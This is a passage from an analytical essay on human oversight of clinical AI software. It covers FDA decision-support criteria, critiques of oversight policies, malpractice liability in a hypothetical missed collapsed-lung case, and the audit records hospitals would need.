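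Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) points out that the FDA doesn't define "clinically appropriate". This matters because the doctor is supposed to judge which option is appropriate. If the software recommends only one antibiotic, the doctor can't tell from that answer whether excluding the others was justified.

The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth condition by describing the software's purpose, its intended patients and the information it needs. They should also explain in plain language how they built and tested it, including what data they used and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the output should show the relevant facts and point out any missing or unexpected data. The most useful information should come first, so that doctors don't have to search through the details. Developers may use other methods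 that also allow independent review.

The advice about missing data could help staff notice faults like the one in Allegheny County's child welfare tool, but only if the software can distinguish a missing value from a true zero.

The FDA doesn't accept that doctors can review software properly when a decision is urgent, because they are unlikely to have time. Its definition of automation bias includes errors of omission, in which someone fails to act because nothing prompted them. The only study it cites on this subject is a 2004 paper on time-critical systems, although researchers have since done many experiments with doctors.

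The fourth condition is about what the software is intended to make possible, so the software's legal status doesn't change if a doctor never opens the explanation. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether users can understand the software, but it doesn't generally require evidence that doctors catch its mistakes.

Replacing recommendations with guidance doesn't exempt software that reads images from clearance, so ConfGuide would need it even though its text contains no verdict. MedGellan would have a better chance of exemption because it uses written records, which count as medical information. But hiding those records from the doctor makes independent review very difficult, and some emergency diagnoses would be too urgent to qualify.

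### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 policies that rely on people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that officials be able to overrule it, and others require human involvement to be meaningful. Green makes two objections.

One problem with policies that leave the final decision to a human is that people can't do what the policies expect. Officials have the authority to reject an algorithm's advice, but they often fail to recognise when it is wrong, and when they overrule it they may make the decision less accurate or less fair.

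The other objection is that oversight rules make faulty tools seem acceptable. A government can answer criticism of an unreliable algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. The developer and the agency then have less reason to fix or abandon the algorithm. The FDA's fourth condition is open to this objection, because the doctor's expected review is part of why the FDA does not check the software before sale.

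People can sometimes correct an algorithm, contrary to the broadest form of the objection about ability. Allegheny County's hotline workers and the physicians in the sepsis trial often improved on bad advice, although Michigan's employees let thousands of false fraud findings through. The evidence supports the narrower claim that nobody should assume oversight works in a new setting without testing it there.

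Removing the requirement for human involvement could also make things worse, since Michigan's software was wrong even more often when it acted alone. Green's second objection applies more directly to the agency's decision to use the software at all.

Green therefore proposes institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision and provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public could then review this justification, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

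This would have forced Michigan to show that its employees could recognise false accusations before it sent them to thousands of people. It also puts the burden on the organisation that chose the software. That organisation can run a trial or refuse to buy the software, while an official with a queue of cases can do neither. Dane County's trial shows that a local court can test a tool on real decisions.

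The proposal has drawbacks. A small agency may lack the money and staff for a trial, and evidence from experienced workers may not apply to their replacements. Delay also harms people when the existing process is bad, and agencies don't have to prove that their unaided officials decide well. A fair version of the proposal would compare the new arrangement with current practice. A small agency could use evidence from a similar agency and then monitor its own results.

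### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the blame can fall on the person working most closely with it, although they had little control over it. The title compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, except that the person protects the technology.

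One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light on the control panel went out when the valve received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. Operator error became a large part of the public explanation, even though the panel had no direct indicator of the valve's position.

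A doctor can be in a similar position if a hospital sets a pace that leaves only seconds for each image, buys software that hides the records, and names the doctor as the person responsible. The doctor would then answer for errors they had no realistic chance of catching.

One reply is that many doctors do have control. A radiologist who has the original image, enough time and the freedom to disagree is not a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for failures they had little control over. A patient harmed by that radiologist's carelessness should be able to hold them accountable. A second reply, from Parsons and Rodman, is that doctors decide differently when they are accountable for the result, but accountability helps only with errors they can prevent.

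The law can also separate blame from payment, since a hospital or insurer usually pays the compensation. But this doesn't fully protect the doctor. In the United States, a national database records malpractice payments made on a doctor's behalf, and hospitals must check it before they let the doctor practise there.

Guidance could make the crumple zone worse by leaving the doctor with more of the blame for the software's errors. If software recommends "no disease", its developer has made a claim that can be proved false, but if it only presents arguments, the developer can say that it never told the doctor what to conclude. Banerjee and colleagues argued that when people make every decision, responsibility can't be shifted, but some should shift if the software's text misled the doctor. Guidance makes it fairer to hold the doctor responsible only if it gives the doctor more real control over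 the decision.

### How jurors judge a missed finding

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked more than 1,300 US adults to act as jurors in an imaginary lawsuit. A radiologist had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and the patient suffered serious harm. The table shows how many participants sided with the patient by finding that the radiologist had failed in their duty of care.

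| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI used | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed it | 50% | 64% |
| AI flagged it | 73% | 79% |

Radiologists who rejected a correct AI alert received much more blame than those who had no AI. When the AI had also missed the finding, radiologists received slightly less blame than those without AI, but these smaller differences could be due to chance.

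This supports McLaughlin and Spiess's assumption that people face a penalty for departing from a recommendation. Suppose software raises 100 alerts, and five are right, but a radiologist rejects them all. The radiologist was correct 95 times, but only the other five patients have a reason to sue. A radiologist who fears those five lawsuits may order tests for all 100 patients.

Giving jurors the AI's error rate can reduce this unfairness. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's alerts were false, blame for rejecting a correct alert fell in the brain-bleed case, with a smaller change in the cancer case. The participants read short descriptions on their own, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and discuss the evidence. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but lawyers negotiate settlements with a jury's likely reaction in mind.

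The study tested only alerts, so it does not show how jurors would respond to software that gives arguments on both sides. They might be more forgiving if the software had also given a good reason to doubt the finding, or they might treat the argument in favour as a warning that the doctor ignored. The answer has practical importance for doctors. The American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which covered 1,692 physicians, found that more than 80% already use AI at work, and lists clear liability rules among the factors that could help its adoption.

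### What patients expect from a doctor's review

A Gallup survey published in November 2026 found that more than half of US adults are comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician can review and override them (Vaidya, 2026, *Patient comfort with AI’s clinical decisions tied to provider oversight*). *Patients Trust AI More Than Doctors Expect* (Yesil, 2026) reports that only 36% of primary care clinicians thought their patients were comfortable, 20 percentage points below the share of patients who were.

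Other surveys suggest that wording matters. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reports that US adults were open to AI in healthcare but generally wanted a person to review its work, based on a Pew survey of 3,488 people in June 2026. In the same survey, 60% said they would be uncomfortable if their own provider relied on AI for their diagnosis and treatment (*Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds*, 2026). "Relied on" suggests that the doctor follows the AI, while "review and override" suggests that the doctor is in charge, but both could describe the same busy clinic.

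These results also support Green's concern about legitimacy. People accept AI partly because they expect a clinician to catch its mistakes, but a survey about comfort can't show whether clinicians actually catch them. Yesil also reports that 89% of healthcare providers used AI in the past year but only 20% had formal training in it, so patients may expect a more careful review than they would get.

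Gallup's question was about the power to override, which a hospital could provide without having a doctor decide every case. Patients comfortable with that power might also accept automated decisions with a quick right of appeal. A survey would have to describe the two arrangements separately to find out.

### A collapsed lung that the guidance left out

Suppose a hospital uses a product built like ConfGuide. A patient arrives with chest pain, and the X-ray shows a small collapsed lung. The software's filter scores the collapsed lung just below the cutoff, so the guidance shown to the doctor discusses only fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. The doctor weighs those arguments, finds neither condition and sends the patient home, but the patient returns the next day much sicker.

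A court would ask whether the doctor was as careful as a reasonably competent doctor would have been in the same position. If most doctors would have seen the collapse on the X-ray, the software's failure to flag it is a poor excuse, because the doctor was supposed to read the whole image. If even good radiologists often miss such a small collapse, the doctor may not have been negligent. The patient would also have to show that the delay caused harm.

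The hospital may have to pay for the doctor's negligence if it employs the doctor. It could also be at fault itself. Its lawyers would need to say whether anyone had told doctors that the text covers only the conditions the filter keeps, how long they had for each image, and whether the hospital tested the software on its own patients. If the hospital chose the cutoff to keep the text short, it accepted some missed findings in exchange for faster reading.

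The developer would have to defend the design and the instructions. A filter that drops one collapsed lung in nine, as ConfGuide's did in testing, might be acceptable in a tool for routine reports but not in an emergency department. Instructions that clearly disclosed this rate would help the developer and make the hospital's choice harder to defend. In the United States, makers of medical devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor instead of the patient. In the EU, new product liability rules explicitly cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, courts will presume a product was defective if its maker fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, unless the maker proves otherwise.

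The main dispute would be about what it meant that the software didn't mention a collapsed lung. If the instructions state that the software checks for 14 conditions and discusses those it rates as possible, a doctor could reasonably take the omission to mean "probably not there". The guidance would then have contained a hidden recommendation. If the instructions state that the list may be incomplete and the doctor must check for everything else, the doctor has less of an excuse. Listing the conditions that the filter dropped on the screen would be much better than either instruction, because the doctor would see the list while reading the X-ray.

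If the AI had instead recommended "no disease", the developer would be in a weaker position, because its software would have given a false result for this patient. One false result doesn't prove a product is defective, since every test misses some cases, but the patient's lawyers could compare the product's error rate with the developer's claims.

The hospital would have to explain how it expected doctors to use the software's answer. If the hospital cut reading times because the software cleared most patients, it encouraged doctors to accept "no disease" without a full check. The doctor could point to the software's recommendation, but would still have to explain why they accepted it. The mock jurors' verdicts suggest that an AI's agreement gives a doctor little protection.

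The doctor would face the greatest legal risk if the guidance had included the collapsed lung and the doctor had rejected it. The patient's lawyer could then show the jury a written argument for the right diagnosis that was on the screen before the patient went home.

### Records that would show what happened

Hospitals usually keep the image and the doctor's final report. These can show that the doctor missed something, but not what part the software played. Investigators would need several other records:

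| What investigators need to know | Record that would show it |
|---|---|
| What the doctor saw | The exact text and marks on the screen, with the time they appeared |
| What the software left out | The score of every condition, including those below the cutoff |
| Whether the software worked as designed | The model's version, its settings and the data it received |
| Whether the software changed the doctor's mind | The doctor's answer before and after seeing the output |
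| Who accepted the risk | The approval of the cutoff, the test results behind it and the instructions given to doctors |
| Whether anyone knew of the problem | Earlier complaints, missed findings and the response to them |

The doctor's first answer is especially useful for judging whether the guidance contributed to a mistake. If the doctor wrote "collapsed lung" and deleted it after reading the guidance, the text probably influenced them. If the first answer didn't mention it, the doctor had already missed it, although better guidance might have corrected the mistake. When the doctor sees the guidance before answering, nobody can tell these two cases apart later. Answering first made no clear difference to accuracy in the heart-sound trial, but it may still be worth doing to create this record.

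Even a complete record of one case can't prove that a doctor looked less carefully for a condition because the software didn't mention it. A hospital could test for this effect across many cases by comparing how often doctors miss a condition when the guidance leaves it out with how often they miss it when they work without guidance.

Keeping records long enough is also important. Once the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, systems will have to log events automatically, and users will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Six months might be enough for a missed collapsed lung but not for a missed breast cancer, which may take two years to appear. The software may have changed several times by then, so running the old image through the current version wouldn't reproduce what the doctor saw.

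Detailed records have drawbacks. Doctors who know that lawyers may read every first answer might list unlikely diagnoses to protect themselves. The time spent reading an image is also easy to misinterpret, because an expert may need only a few seconds for a clear one. Hospitals could reduce these problems by recording doctors' answers and the AI's outputs but not every click, and by using the data mainly to find faults in the system.

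If only the developer stores the scores below the cutoff, the patient and the doctor may not know that the software nearly flagged the collapsed lung. A hospital can avoid this by requiring in its contract that the scores go into its own records.
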